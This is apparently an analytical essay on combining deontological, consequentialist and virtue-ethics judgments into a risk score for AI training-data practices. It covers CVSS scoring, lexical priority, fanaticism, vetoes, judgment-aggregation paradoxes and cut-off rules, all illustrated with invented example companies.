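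Before she reads the paper, there is a 60% chance that it will support A if A is true. Always choosing the bold plan therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under A, while always choosing the safe plan has a value of 4. The figures under B are the same. Her method thus commits her to a course of action that is worse under both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing their units.

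The available plans depend on what the paper argues, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer example without this feature. The auditor could also reply that she would choose a policy in advance and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore what she learned from the paper, and that options she can no longer choose should not affect her decision. He admits that this second principle may look less plausible to someone who rejects consequentialism, and suggests treating both theories as forms of consequentialism. So the argument is somewhat weaker against an auditor who takes deontology seriously, since a deontologist may think that earlier commitments matter in their own right.

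Gustafsson still thinks exchange rates between theories look arbitrary. But an auditor who picks one and keeps to it avoids the problem, even if her choice is odd. Suppose she counts a unit of B as worth a tenth of a unit of A. She would then choose the bold plan if the paper supported A and the safe plan if it supported B. This policy has an expected value of 4.6 under A and 2.8 under B, so it is better than always playing safe under one theory and worse under the other. For training data, this is a reason to publish a fixed exchange rate before the first audit and not adjust it from case to case, though it doesn't show that the rate is correct.

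### What happened to the model for the ERS

The designers of CVSS, the score for software vulnerabilities on which Khan and Prithula modelled the ERS, have faced similar objections. In version 3, an analyst rates a vulnerability on eight scales, such as how close an attacker has to be, each with a few ordered categories. A formula converts the categories into numbers and combines them, at one point raising a term to the fifteenth power. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports the criticism that the categories are ordinal and that nothing in the specification justifies doing arithmetic on them. The paper compares this arithmetic to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Spring was one of the critics before he worked on this study.

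Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but they defend using the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. The designers had not derived the formula from a theory of severity. In *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion 2017), a contributor to CVSS summarised the procedure as "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit". One can therefore test the formula by comparing its scores with expert judgments. Twelve experts compared 66 types of vulnerability, which cover about 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. On a scale from 0 to 10, the official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest scores that fitted the experts' combined judgments. The study did not test how well the formula works for the rarer types.

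Version 4, released in November 2023, derives its scores from a ranking based on expert comparisons, whereas version 3 used a formula to produce the ranking from numbers. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. The difference in points between two groups predicts how often an expert would judge the higher one more severe. Five members of the committee then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the designers averaged their choices. Finally, the designers fitted the groups to the available scores and added small adjustments for differences within each group.

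The ERS still uses the older design but lacks the evidence that supports it. Its examples are two invented companies, which cannot show whether the scores match anyone's considered ranking of real practices. Someone could test this, or rebuild the ERS from comparisons, as FIRST did with CVSS.

This would improve the arithmetic, but it would not settle disagreements between frameworks. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, guidance from a security centre that avoids numerical scores, says numbers are more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure. CVSS experts may disagree about particular vulnerabilities, but they are all trying to judge technical severity. A deontologist and a consequentialist who compare a licensed corpus with a scraped one are looking for different things. If 60 deontologists and 40 consequentialists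 made the comparison, the Elo method would rate the licensed corpus higher, and with the numbers reversed it would rate the scraped one higher. The points would accurately predict how the next panel member would vote, but they would depend on whom the auditor had invited.

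## Can a sum respect a duty that must not be traded away?

Adding scores lets a good result on one item make up for a bad result on another. A school that averages exam marks accepts that a strong algebra paper can offset a weak geometry paper. This is harder to accept in ethics, because some people believe in duties that no amount of good elsewhere can outweigh.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if a single violation of it is worse than any number of violations of the other. In his main example, killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. Kant apparently thought we may never lie, even to protect others from harm. A deontologist could take the same view of training on people's private data without their consent.

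A sum cannot respect a duty that must never be traded away if harm has no upper limit. If a breach of consent adds 1,000 points of risk and each unit of harm adds one, a practice that causes 1,001 units of harm scores worse than the breach. Raising the penalty for the breach only raises the amount of harm needed to outweigh it.

### Safeguards in place of consent

The ERS lets a surprisingly small advantage in safeguards make up for a lack of consent. Suppose two more companies, Gamma and Delta, both train on private messages that identify their writers. Gamma took the messages without anyone's permission. It ignores the writers' privacy requests, offers no opt-out and gives no attribution, but it has every safeguard and complete documentation. Delta has permission and consent for everything, but its safeguards for people are insufficient and its data could lead to one kind of accidental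 harm. With the corrected harm formula, they score as follows.

| Part of the score | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 1.5 | 0 |
| Harm | 0 | 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Transparency | 0 | 2 |
| Target rights | 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 | 0 |
| Total | 2.625 | 2.75 |

Gamma fails every question about permission, consent and privacy, yet it gets the better score. A consequentialist might agree with this ranking, since Delta may well be more dangerous. A deontologist would probably criticise Delta's carelessness too, but she could hardly accept that Gamma's precautions make up for what it did to the writers.

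Gamma could behave even worse without changing its score. If it planned to blackmail the people whose messages it took, the auditor would answer yes to Q3.4, about intended harm to the people in the data. For a company without safeguards, this would add 1.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, but, as with Alpha, sufficient safeguards cancel the addition and the score stays at 2.625. An honest auditor could still call the safeguards sufficient, as Khan and Prithula did for Alpha, because a company can protect its data well against leaks and outsiders while intending to misuse it itself. The multiplication lets safeguards offset more harm than they could in a plain sum, where they could offset only a fixed amount.

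### Raising the weight

The simplest fix is to add more points for breaches of duty. A finite weight is enough in the ERS because the questionnaire caps the harm and transparency scores at a combined 7.375. In any coherent set of answers, the smallest possible breach in sourcing or target rights adds 0.1. If the auditor multiplies those two scores by 75, even that breach adds 7.5, so every practice with a breach scores worse than every practice without one.

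The highest possible total is then 204.25. If the auditor scales this back to a range of 0 to 10, harm and missing safeguards together can add only about 0.36 points. A regulator would have trouble telling a careful developer from a reckless one from the scores.

If harm has no upper limit, the weight has to be infinite, and then a tiny risk counts as much as a large one. Smith imagines a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three medications. The chance of a deadly reaction is 20% for the first, 1% for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. If a death is infinitely bad, then so is any chance of a death, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest medication. Likewise, an auditor who puts an infinite weight on consent has no reason to prefer a filter that misses almost none of the private messages to one that misses a fifth of them.

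### Fanaticism

A very large weight also lets a framework decide everything even when the auditor hardly believes in it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room because the robot would save two people there on average. The other 1% is in a deontological theory with an especially strong duty to save someone visibly in danger.

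| Choice | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. Szabo and colleagues call a method fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any starting set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with no more than that much credence that determine the ranking on their own. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst evaluation by any theory is least bad, is too.

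They also propose two alternatives for theories that share a scale. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme evaluations at each end, up to a fixed share of the credence, and averages the rest. If the share is 10%, theories with a total credence of 10% or less can't dominate the result, but theories with more still can. The weighted median, which is the evaluation with at most half the credence above it and at most half below, is not fanatical at any level below one half.

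The median achieves this by ignoring how much is at stake. Suppose the auditor has the same credences as before in the three frameworks, and their judges give Gamma and Delta these risk scores:

| Framework | Credence | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.35 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | 2 | 6 |
| Virtue | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| Weighted mean | | 352.05 | 3.75 |
| Weighted median | | 5 | 4 |

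Delta wins by either method. But the deontological judge could lower her score for Gamma from 1,000 to 6 without changing the median, whereas Gamma would win if the virtue judge lowered hers from 5 to 3. The median therefore protects the auditor from a fanatical deontologist, but it can't express a duty that must not be traded away. If one framework has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median, which Szabo and colleagues admit may seem a serious drawback.

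MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who can save ten lives by telling a lie but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Under expected choiceworthiness, he must not lie, which they find absurd. In practice the result is worse, because he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, the expected values are undefined and the method gives no recommendation.

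Their main reply is that the same problem arises for ordinary risks, such as a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as ordinal and using the Borda rule, which keeps the infinite number out of the calculation. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts the main reply. One standard solution for ordinary risks is to cap value, but some serious moral theories have no cap. For example, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being thinks the world keeps getting better as more happy people are added. Baker also argues that rescaling the theories, as in variance normalisation, prevents fanaticism only by making the method insensitive to the stakes.

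Fanaticism can favour the consequentialist rather than the deontologist. An auditor who accepts an enormous number for a breach of consent has no obvious reason to refuse one from a consequentialist who thinks a slightly better model might save billions of lives.

### Checking duties first

Another repair is to stop adding duties to everything else. *ASTOR*, a 2026 paper on translating people's requirements into mathematical problems, contrasts two ways of handling preferences that one cannot fully satisfy. Weighted penalties add the violations into one sum, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in another. With a lexicographic order, as the paper defines it, one minimises the most important violations before considering the next group, so an improvement in a less important group never makes up for a loss in a more important one. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the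 second letter only if the first letters match.

One can also rank whole theories this way. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a choice between stealing insulin, which is best under a utilitarian theory, and waiting, which is best under an absolutist one. If the absolutist theory ranks higher, the decision is to wait, whatever the utilitarian theory implies.

This avoids the problem with infinite weights. Smith's version gives each outcome a pair of numbers, such as (−1, 0) for a death and (0, −1) for a headache, and calculates the expected value of each number separately. The doctor's three medications then differ in the first number, and the safest one ranks highest.

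The auditor could apply a lexical order to the ERS by comparing the total for sourcing and target rights first and using harm and transparency only to break ties. The table adds two more invented companies.

| Company | Duties | Everything else | Sum | Rank by sum | Lexical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma: takes private messages, has full safeguards | 2.625 | 0 | 2.625 | 2nd | 4th |
| Delta: has permission, lacks safeguards for people | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3rd | 1st |
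| Epsilon: omits a required attribution, otherwise faultless | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1st | 3rd |
| Zeta: has permission, gives the worst answers on everything else | 0 | 7.375 | 7.375 | 4th | 2nd |

Gamma now comes last, as the deontologist wanted. But Epsilon, which forgot to credit a source, ranks below Zeta, which intends to use its data to hurt people. Few deontologists would accept this, since they also recognize a duty not to harm. They could move intended harm into the group of duties, but the auditor would then have to weigh intended harm against missing consent, the kind of trade-off the lexical order was meant to avoid.

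Risk causes a further difficulty, because if any chance of a breach takes priority over everything else, the auditor must prefer a filter that is very slightly better at removing private messages, even if it makes the model far more dangerous in other ways. Smith suggests that one may ignore risks below some small threshold, as most people do when they drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend headache pills, but he acknowledges that such a threshold makes the theory unstable. Suppose the auditor ignores risks below one in a million, and each post in a collection of a billion has a one in ten million chance of being a private message that the filter missed. Every post passes when judged alone, but the collection almost certainly includes some private messages, about a hundred on average.

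Smith's own solution is to ignore a risk when its outcome would be abnormal, rather than when it is improbable. That may work for the drive to the pharmacy, but it would help the auditor less, because nobody would find it abnormal for a filter to miss a few messages in a billion.

### A veto before the score

A veto is a simpler version of the same idea. The auditor rejects every practice that breaks certain duties and scores only the rest. Some recent proposals for AI systems work like this. In *Formal Raising* (2026), a system may not choose an action that breaks a hard rule, such as the ban on discrimination, if it has an alternative that breaks none. If every option breaks a hard rule, the system reports this instead of picking the least bad one. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists privacy and consent among the objectives that may need to be hard or nearly hard limits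 in some contexts. It also allows limits based on probability, since it is often uncertain whether an action respects a limit.

For training data, the auditor could reserve the veto for serious breaches. Gamma would fail at once, while Epsilon would get a low risk score and a reminder about the attribution. This is much closer to what most people would want than the full lexical order is.

However, a veto gives one framework special authority. In the forum case, the deontological judge rejects the permission, so the plan fails before anyone considers the harm or the virtue judge's approval. The deontological judge can block any plan for lack of consent whether the auditor's credence in her framework is 35% or 1%, so the veto has much the same effect as an infinite weight. Giving every framework a veto would be fairer, but like the unanimity rule, it would block any plan to which even one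 framework objects.

### Giving each framework its own subject

A more attractive compromise would give the deontological judge the final say on consent and privacy, and the consequentialist the final say on harm. But *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that such arrangements can override a view that all the judges share.

Let A be "the material includes private data" and B be "training causes serious harm". The deontological judge decides whether A is true, and the consequentialist judge decides whether "if A, then B" is true.

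| Judge | A | If A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (decides A) | Yes | No | No |
| Consequentialist (decides "if A then B") | No | Yes | No |
| Virtue | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication |

Each judge is consistent. The deontological judge counts any message with a name in it as private but expects no serious harm from using it. The consequentialist judge thinks using private data would cause serious harm but believes the filter has removed it all, and the virtue judge agrees with her. The group has to accept both that the data includes private messages and that using private data would cause serious harm. Together, these judgments imply that training causes serious harm, which none of the judges believes.

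The paradox is named after Amartya Sen's 1970 result that people's rights to decide private matters, such as what to read, can conflict with the Pareto principle. Dietrich and List prove a more general version. If two judges each have the final say on at least one proposition, no rule can accept every profile, respect unanimity and always give a consistent result. The theorem holds for every connected agenda. An agenda is connected if, for any two of its propositions, some answer to one conflicts with some answer to the other, perhaps only when one assumes further propositions that are compatible with each answer separately. In the example, A and "if A then B" conflict once one assumes that B is false. In the proof, each of the two judges gives one of the conflicting answers, and everyone accepts the further propositions. The result must then include all of these, so it is inconsistent.

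The forum agenda is connected too. Suppose the deontological judge has the final say on P, about permission, and the consequentialist judge has the final say on Q, about harm. In the case of the publisher that planned to replace some of its authors, the deontological judge accepted only P, the consequentialist only Q, and the virtue judge neither. Under the forum company's standard, all three would have to reject the publisher's plan. This division of labour would still result in approval, because the deontological judge accepts P and the consequentialist accepts Q.

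Replacing full control with vetoes does not solve the problem if the result must also be complete. Dietrich and List find that the problem disappears if at least one judge defers to the others on their subjects, or if the subjects are logically unconnected. Neither is likely here. A deontologist has no reason to defer to a consequentialist about harm when they disagree about what counts as harm, and the company's standard connects permission and harm through R.

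The auditor therefore has to decide whether each framework's final say or the unanimous view should prevail. Dietrich and List note that for experts on matters of fact, this depends partly on which is more likely to be right. If the deontological judge is better at recognising private data and the consequentialist at predicting its effects, the unanimous view about B may be a shared mistake. But in the publisher's case, the judges disagree about what counts as adequate permission, and it is hard to see what would make one framework the expert on that. It seems safer to withdraw a framework's final say whenever it would overturn a unanimous verdict.

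Adjusting credences to the case can also override unanimity. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest lowering one's credence in a consequentialist theory for actions whose effects are hard to predict. Suppose the deontologist gives practices X and Y risk scores of 8 and 7, and the consequentialist gives them 3 and 2, so both rate X as riskier. The effects of X are well known, so the auditor gives the consequentialist 80% of the weight for X. The effects of Y are obscure, so the consequentialist gets only 20% for Y. The expected risk is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 for X and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 for Y, which reverses the ranking that both frameworks share. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such reversals. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think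 it is necessarily a flaw. An auditor would find the result hard to defend, because the company could point out that both frameworks rate X as riskier.

### Deontologists who accept thresholds

All these repairs assume that the deontologist's duties are absolute, but many deontologists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who could save a great many people from a hidden nuclear device by torturing one innocent person, and finds only two very plausible deontological responses. Absolutists refuse whatever the consequences, while threshold deontologists accept that the duty not to torture gives way once the consequences are terrible enough. The philosopher Tyler Cook writes of the "abundance of moderate deontologists", and defends their position against Saul Smilansky's objection that it isn't really deontological.

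If duties have thresholds, finite weights may be fair to deontologists. This is most plausible if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that a minor breach needs a modest justification and a grave one needs an enormous one. A weighted sum works in roughly this way. According to the encyclopedia, one can perhaps show that a view with this kind of threshold always gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself. A fixed threshold fits a sum less well and is more like a veto with an exception for emergencies, because benefits below the threshold don't count against the duty at all.

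A moderate deontologist would still want much larger weights than those in the ERS. If the auditor multiplies the scores for sourcing and target rights by 10, Epsilon scores 2.5, Delta 2.75, Zeta 7.375 and Gamma 26.25. A forgotten attribution now ranks as slightly less serious than missing safeguards, and taking private messages without any permission ranks as the most serious. Many moderate deontologists could probably accept this order, though not everyone would rank Gamma as worse than Zeta. The number 10 is arbitrary, but critics say the same about thresholds. Nobody has explained well why torture should become permissible to save a thousand people but not nine hundred.

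The two cases differ in whether the breach was necessary, and no choice of weights can remove that difference. A threshold deontologist allows a breach of duty when it is needed to prevent a disaster. A hospital that trained a model on patients' records during an epidemic, with no time to ask them, might have such an excuse. Gamma does not, because instead of taking the messages without permission, it could have asked the writers and installed the same safeguards. The ERS gives Gamma credit for its precautions whether or not the breach was necessary. The test in *Formal Raising*, which rules out a violation whenever a clean alternative exists, is closer to what even a moderate deontologist would require.

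## What happens when a score is turned into approval or rejection?

Whatever weights or vetoes go into a score, somebody eventually has to decide whether the company may train its model. A regulator would normally set a cut-off, approving every practice on one side and rejecting every practice on the other. If the regulator wants yes-or-no answers to several connected questions, the contradictions that scoring seemed to avoid can return.

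### The forum case in thirds

Suppose the auditor gives each framework a credence of 1/3. As before, a proposition's support is the total credence of the frameworks that accept it.

| Framework | Credence | P: permission is adequate | Q: harm is contained | R: both hold, so the practice is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 1/3 | No | Yes | No |
| Consequentialist | 1/3 | Yes | No | No |
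| Virtue | 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) has the same three numbers in its example of how to turn yes-or-no judgments into degrees of belief.

These numbers are coherent as probabilities, like the earlier totals from unequal credences. They would suit someone who is sure that exactly one of the three judges is right about everything but has no idea which. P and Q are each true in two of the three possibilities, and they are true together in one.

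If the auditor accepts every proposition with more than half the support and rejects the rest, she accepts P and Q and rejects R, just as the majority did. Any cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 gives the same result.

### Why averages stay coherent

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the support for a proposition is the average of the judges' answers. The main requirement on probabilities is additivity, which means that the probability that either of two mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their probabilities. If every judge's numbers are additive, their weighted averages are too, as long as each judge's weight stays the same across propositions.

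Changing the weights from question to question can break coherence. Suppose the auditor gives the deontological judge 80% of the weight on P and the consequentialist 80% on Q, because those are their special concerns. On each of these questions, the other two judges get 10% each, and all three have equal weight on R. The support is then 0.2 for P, 0.2 for Q and 1/3 for R. This makes R more probable than P, even though R cannot be true unless P is.

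If there are more than two possible situations, weighted averages are the only rules for combining judges' probabilities that satisfy both independence and unanimity preservation. Independence requires the collective probability of each event to depend only on the judges' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt the judges' probabilities if all the judges agree on everything. The forum case has four possible situations, since P and Q can each be true or false, so the result applies. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit the result to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, who published it in the early 1980s.

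The proof relies on additivity. When two events A and B exclude each other and leave some third possibility open, every judge can give B a probability of 0, and the two conditions then make the group do so too. "A or B" then has the same probability as A, for each judge and for the group, so the same formula must apply to both events. Repeating this step shows that a single formula covers every event. Additivity also requires the formula's result for a sum of probabilities to equal the sum of its results for each one. Only weighted sums have this property if the results must stay between 0 and 1, and unanimity preservation makes the weights add up to 1.

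In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), Dietrich and List point out that the same kinds of conditions lead to averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments. An auditor can report a probability of 2/3, but a yes-or-no judgment has no value between yes and no.

As a side effect, averaging can link questions that no judge considers linked. Each forum judge is certain about both P and Q, so learning that permission is adequate would not change her view of harm. But in the averaged probabilities, learning P lowers the probability of Q from 2/3 to 1/2, because it rules out the deontological judge, who accepts Q. This seems harmless here, since the link reflects the auditor's uncertainty about which framework is right.

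### The lottery paradox

Philosophers knew about the problem with cut-offs before anyone wrote about judgment aggregation. In 1961 Henry Kyburg described what is now called the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which most people would consider high enough to believe that it will lose. But someone who believes this of every ticket has to conclude that no ticket will win, even though she knows that one will. For any cut-off below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

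The Lockean thesis is the idea that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) also mentions David Makinson's preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. Similarly, an auditor who is 95% sure of each of the 23 answers in the ERS questionnaire has only a 31% chance of getting them all right, if her mistakes are independent.

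The forum case has the same structure as a lottery with three tickets and one winner. Exactly one judge is right, and each has a 2/3 chance of being wrong. Among the three positions, P is true exactly when the deontological judge's position is wrong, Q when the consequentialist's is wrong, and not-R when the virtue judge's is wrong. By accepting P, Q and not-R, the auditor concludes that all three judges are wrong, even though one of them must be right.

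### The theorem about cut-offs

A more sophisticated rule might do better than a simple cut-off. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, proved that none can if it has to meet four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every coherent assignment of probabilities.
- Consistency and completeness: the accepted propositions never contradict each other, and they include each proposition or its negation.
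- Independence: whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on that proposition's probability.
- Certainty preservation: if every probability is already 0 or 1, the rule accepts the propositions with probability 1 and no others.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the agenda has at least two separate issues that could go either way, and that combining any propositions on the agenda using "and" or "not" gives another proposition on the agenda. The theorem covers rules that set a separate cut-off for each proposition, and even unusual rules such as accepting a proposition only when its probability is between 60% and 70%.

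The proof starts by assuming that a rule meets all four conditions. That rule could then be used to combine the judgments of any group, by calculating the share of judges who accept each proposition and treating those shares as probabilities. The resulting aggregation rule would accept every profile, always be consistent and complete, satisfy independence and preserve full agreement. It would also be anonymous, because the shares do not show who holds which view. But the theorem behind Arrow's result allows only dictatorships here, and a dictatorship is not anonymous, so no rule can meet all four conditions.

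Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn had already made the connection in the opposite direction. In their 2007 article *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, they derived impossibility theorems for anonymous judgment aggregation from results about probability and belief. Dietrich and List note that the Arrow-type theorem cannot be derived this way, because probabilities leave out the information about who believes what that a full profile contains.

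The forum agenda contains only P, Q, R and their negations, which makes it too small for the theorem to apply. Dietrich and List give a rule for such agendas: accept P, Q or R if its probability is 1, and otherwise accept its negation. They call the rule "degenerate", and with the frameworks' support as the probability, it is the familiar veto rule. The rule becomes inconsistent if the auditor also asks whether at least one of P and Q is true. All three judges say yes, so the rule accepts "P or Q" while rejecting both P and Q. With this question on the agenda, no rule meets the four conditions.

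Giving up completeness helps little. If the accepted propositions must still be consistent and include everything on the agenda that follows from them, the only rule left for the richer agendas is to accept what is certain. For example, if the cut-off is 90% and P and Q each have a probability of 92%, the probability of R could be as low as 84%. The auditor would then accept both premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. The same can happen with any cut-off below 100%.

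Skipping the averaging does not help either. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that go directly from several judges' probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts. If a rule treats all judges and all propositions alike and accepts whatever follows from its verdicts, then even on an agenda like the forum's it can accept only what every judge is certain of. (They also assume that the rule accepts every profile and respects unanimous certainty.)

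Dietrich and List (2019) show in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs* that the impossibility remains even if several sets of verdicts are permissible for the same probabilities. It holds as long as high probabilities short of certainty sometimes oblige the auditor to accept a proposition, and this obligation depends only on the proposition's own probability. They conclude that the problem comes from deciding proposition by proposition.

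### When the numbers do not measure support

These theorems are about probabilities, and most risk scores are not probabilities. The theorems do not apply to the ERS of Khan and Prithula, for example. In the ERS, a developer without permission for training gets 0.25 points, which does not mean there is a 25% chance that permission is missing. An ERS total is also never lower than any of its parts, whereas the probability that two things are both true never exceeds the probability of either.

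They come closer to applying to the MTEST method's ratings, which run from −3 to +3. The forum judges' average ratings were +1, +1 and −1. These lie two thirds, two thirds and one third of the way up the scale, matching the earlier numbers, but only because every judge gave either −3 or +3. With ratings in between, a framework could favour both a proposition and its negation, and the two can't both have probabilities above one half.

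A regulator who applies a single cut-off to a total score cannot contradict herself, because she makes only one judgment. But she does not judge the reasons behind it, so a company that fails does not learn what to fix.

The obvious improvement is to give each part of the score its own cut-off. Suppose the regulator allows at most 1 point each for sourcing, harm and target rights, 2 points for transparency and 4 points overall. The table applies these limits to the forum plan, as scored by an auditor who accepts both the deontological and the consequentialist objections, and to Gamma, the company that took private messages without permission.

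| Part of the score | Cut-off | Forum plan | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 1 | 1.0 (pass) | 1.5 (fail) |
| Harm | 1 | 0.75 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| Transparency | 2 | 2.0 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| Target rights | 1 | 0.675 (pass) | 1.125 (fail) |
| Total | 4 | 4.425 (fail) | 2.625 (pass) |

The forum plan passes every part but fails overall, while Gamma fails two parts but passes overall. No other cut-off for the total would make both overall verdicts match the parts, because the forum plan has the higher total.

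The same problem arises with other cut-offs. In this example, the cut-offs for the parts add up to 5. If the cut-off for the total is lower than their sum, a practice can stay just within every limit and still fail overall. If it is equal or higher, a practice can exceed one limit and still pass overall because its other scores are low. The only exceptions are scores whose parts cannot vary freely enough to produce such cases.

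The regulator could defend the forum result by saying that several tolerable concerns can add up to an intolerable one, just as a student can narrowly pass every exam and still miss the average required for a degree. This defense is consistent if passing a part means only that the part is not bad enough to fail the practice by itself. But the regulator would contradict itself by using this defense after announcing, as the forum company did, that a practice is acceptable exactly when every part is.

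### Looking at all the propositions together

Dietrich and List think the only compelling solution is to let the verdict on one proposition depend on the probabilities of others. Two rules the auditor already knows do this. Premise voting approves the forum plan, and choosing the closest consistent set of answers ends in a tie.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a more cautious rule in 2013. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), the rule is to accept only the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above one half after one learns any information compatible with it.

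With equal credences, not-R has a probability of 2/3 but is not stable. If the auditor learned that Q was true, she could rule out the consequentialist position, and the probability of not-R would fall to one half. The rule therefore gives no verdict on P, Q or R. With the earlier credences of 0.35 for the deontological framework, 0.40 for the consequentialist one and 0.25 for virtue ethics, the probability of not-R would be 58% after learning Q and 62% after learning P. Not-R is therefore stable and the plan fails, but the auditor still has no verdict on the reasons.

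When no framework has more than half the credence and one has less than each of the others, Leitgeb's rule in effect ignores that framework and accepts what the other two agree on. The accepted judgments are always consistent, but small differences in credence can change the outcome. The rule would give no verdict on the plan if virtue ethics had 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each, but would reject it if virtue ethics had 0.32 and the others 0.34 each.

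Dietrich and List also suggest applying the cut-off to a set of verdicts as a whole. With equal credences and a cut-off of one half, the auditor may report that permission is adequate, that harm is contained, or that the practice is unacceptable, since each has a probability of 2/3. She cannot report any two together, because each pair has a probability of only 1/3. This describes her position accurately, but she must still choose which of the three to report.

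### Publishing less or deciding less

The auditor could instead publish fewer verdicts. If she publishes only her verdicts on P and Q, they cannot contradict each other, because the two propositions are logically independent. But the company knows its own standard and will infer that the plan has passed. Publishing only the rejection of R avoids this but withholds the reasons. In either case, if she still uses the same cut-off for all three propositions in private, she has only hidden the contradiction.

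Leaving some questions undecided is more honest. On the forum agenda, any cut-off above 2/3 guarantees consistency, for the same reason that a supermajority of more than two thirds does. But the verdicts may be awkwardly incomplete. If P and Q each have a probability of 70% and R has 40%, the auditor accepts both premises but has no verdict on the conclusion. The cut-off must also rise with the number of conditions in the standard. A standard that requires 23 conditions at once would need a cut-off above 23/24, or about 96%.

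A regulator must decide whether the company may go ahead, but she can leave the reasons open. Under a rule described by Dietrich and List, she lists the questions that need an answer and then chooses the most probable set of verdicts that answers them. If R is the only question on the list, she rejects the forum plan with a support of 2/3 and gives no verdict on P or Q.

This is probably the most useful remedy for the forum company, provided the regulator explains why she left the reasons open. The company would learn that it could reverse the decision either by obtaining explicit permission, which would satisfy the deontological judge, or by showing that harm was contained, which would satisfy the consequentialist. Either change would raise support for R to 2/3.

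## Must the reasons agree, or only the verdicts?

A regulator who rejects the forum plan but leaves the reasons open assumes that people can share a verdict without sharing the reasons for it. Some philosophers think a shared verdict is enough for a public decision, while others think people must also agree on the reasons. The difference matters for any score said to rest on a consensus, because the consensus could be about verdicts, reasons, or neither. The ERS has neither kind of consensus. Its ten theories support general principles, often only conditionally, but nobody asked what verdict each theory gives on a particular practice, or whether the theories share their reasons.

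### Two accounts of public reason

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) contrasts two extreme views. On the minimal liberal account, a group should decide only what to do, and its members should keep their reasons private. On the comprehensive deliberative account, the group should also decide on its reasons and be able to defend them in public. Most philosophers are somewhere in between. John Rawls, for example, wanted public decisions to rest on political reasons that people with different worldviews can share, rather than metaphysical ones.

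Suppose every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, a third for scientific reasons, a third for religious reasons and a third for economic reasons. A minimal liberal would tell them to protect it without giving an official reason, since a declaration about God's creation would only offend the atheists. If the legislature votes on the reasons instead, each one loses by two to one, and the habitat gets no protection even though every member wanted to protect it.

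The forum company's auditor has good reason to prefer the deliberative account, because the company needs to know what to fix. But voting on reasons can also lead to the opposite error, approving a practice that everybody rejects.

### Three conditions, three objections

In the earlier case, the company adds a third condition, that the authors get a fair share of the benefit, and each judge thinks the practice fails a different condition.

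| Judge | Permission is adequate | Harm is contained | Benefit is shared | The practice is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consequentialist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Virtue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (0–3) |

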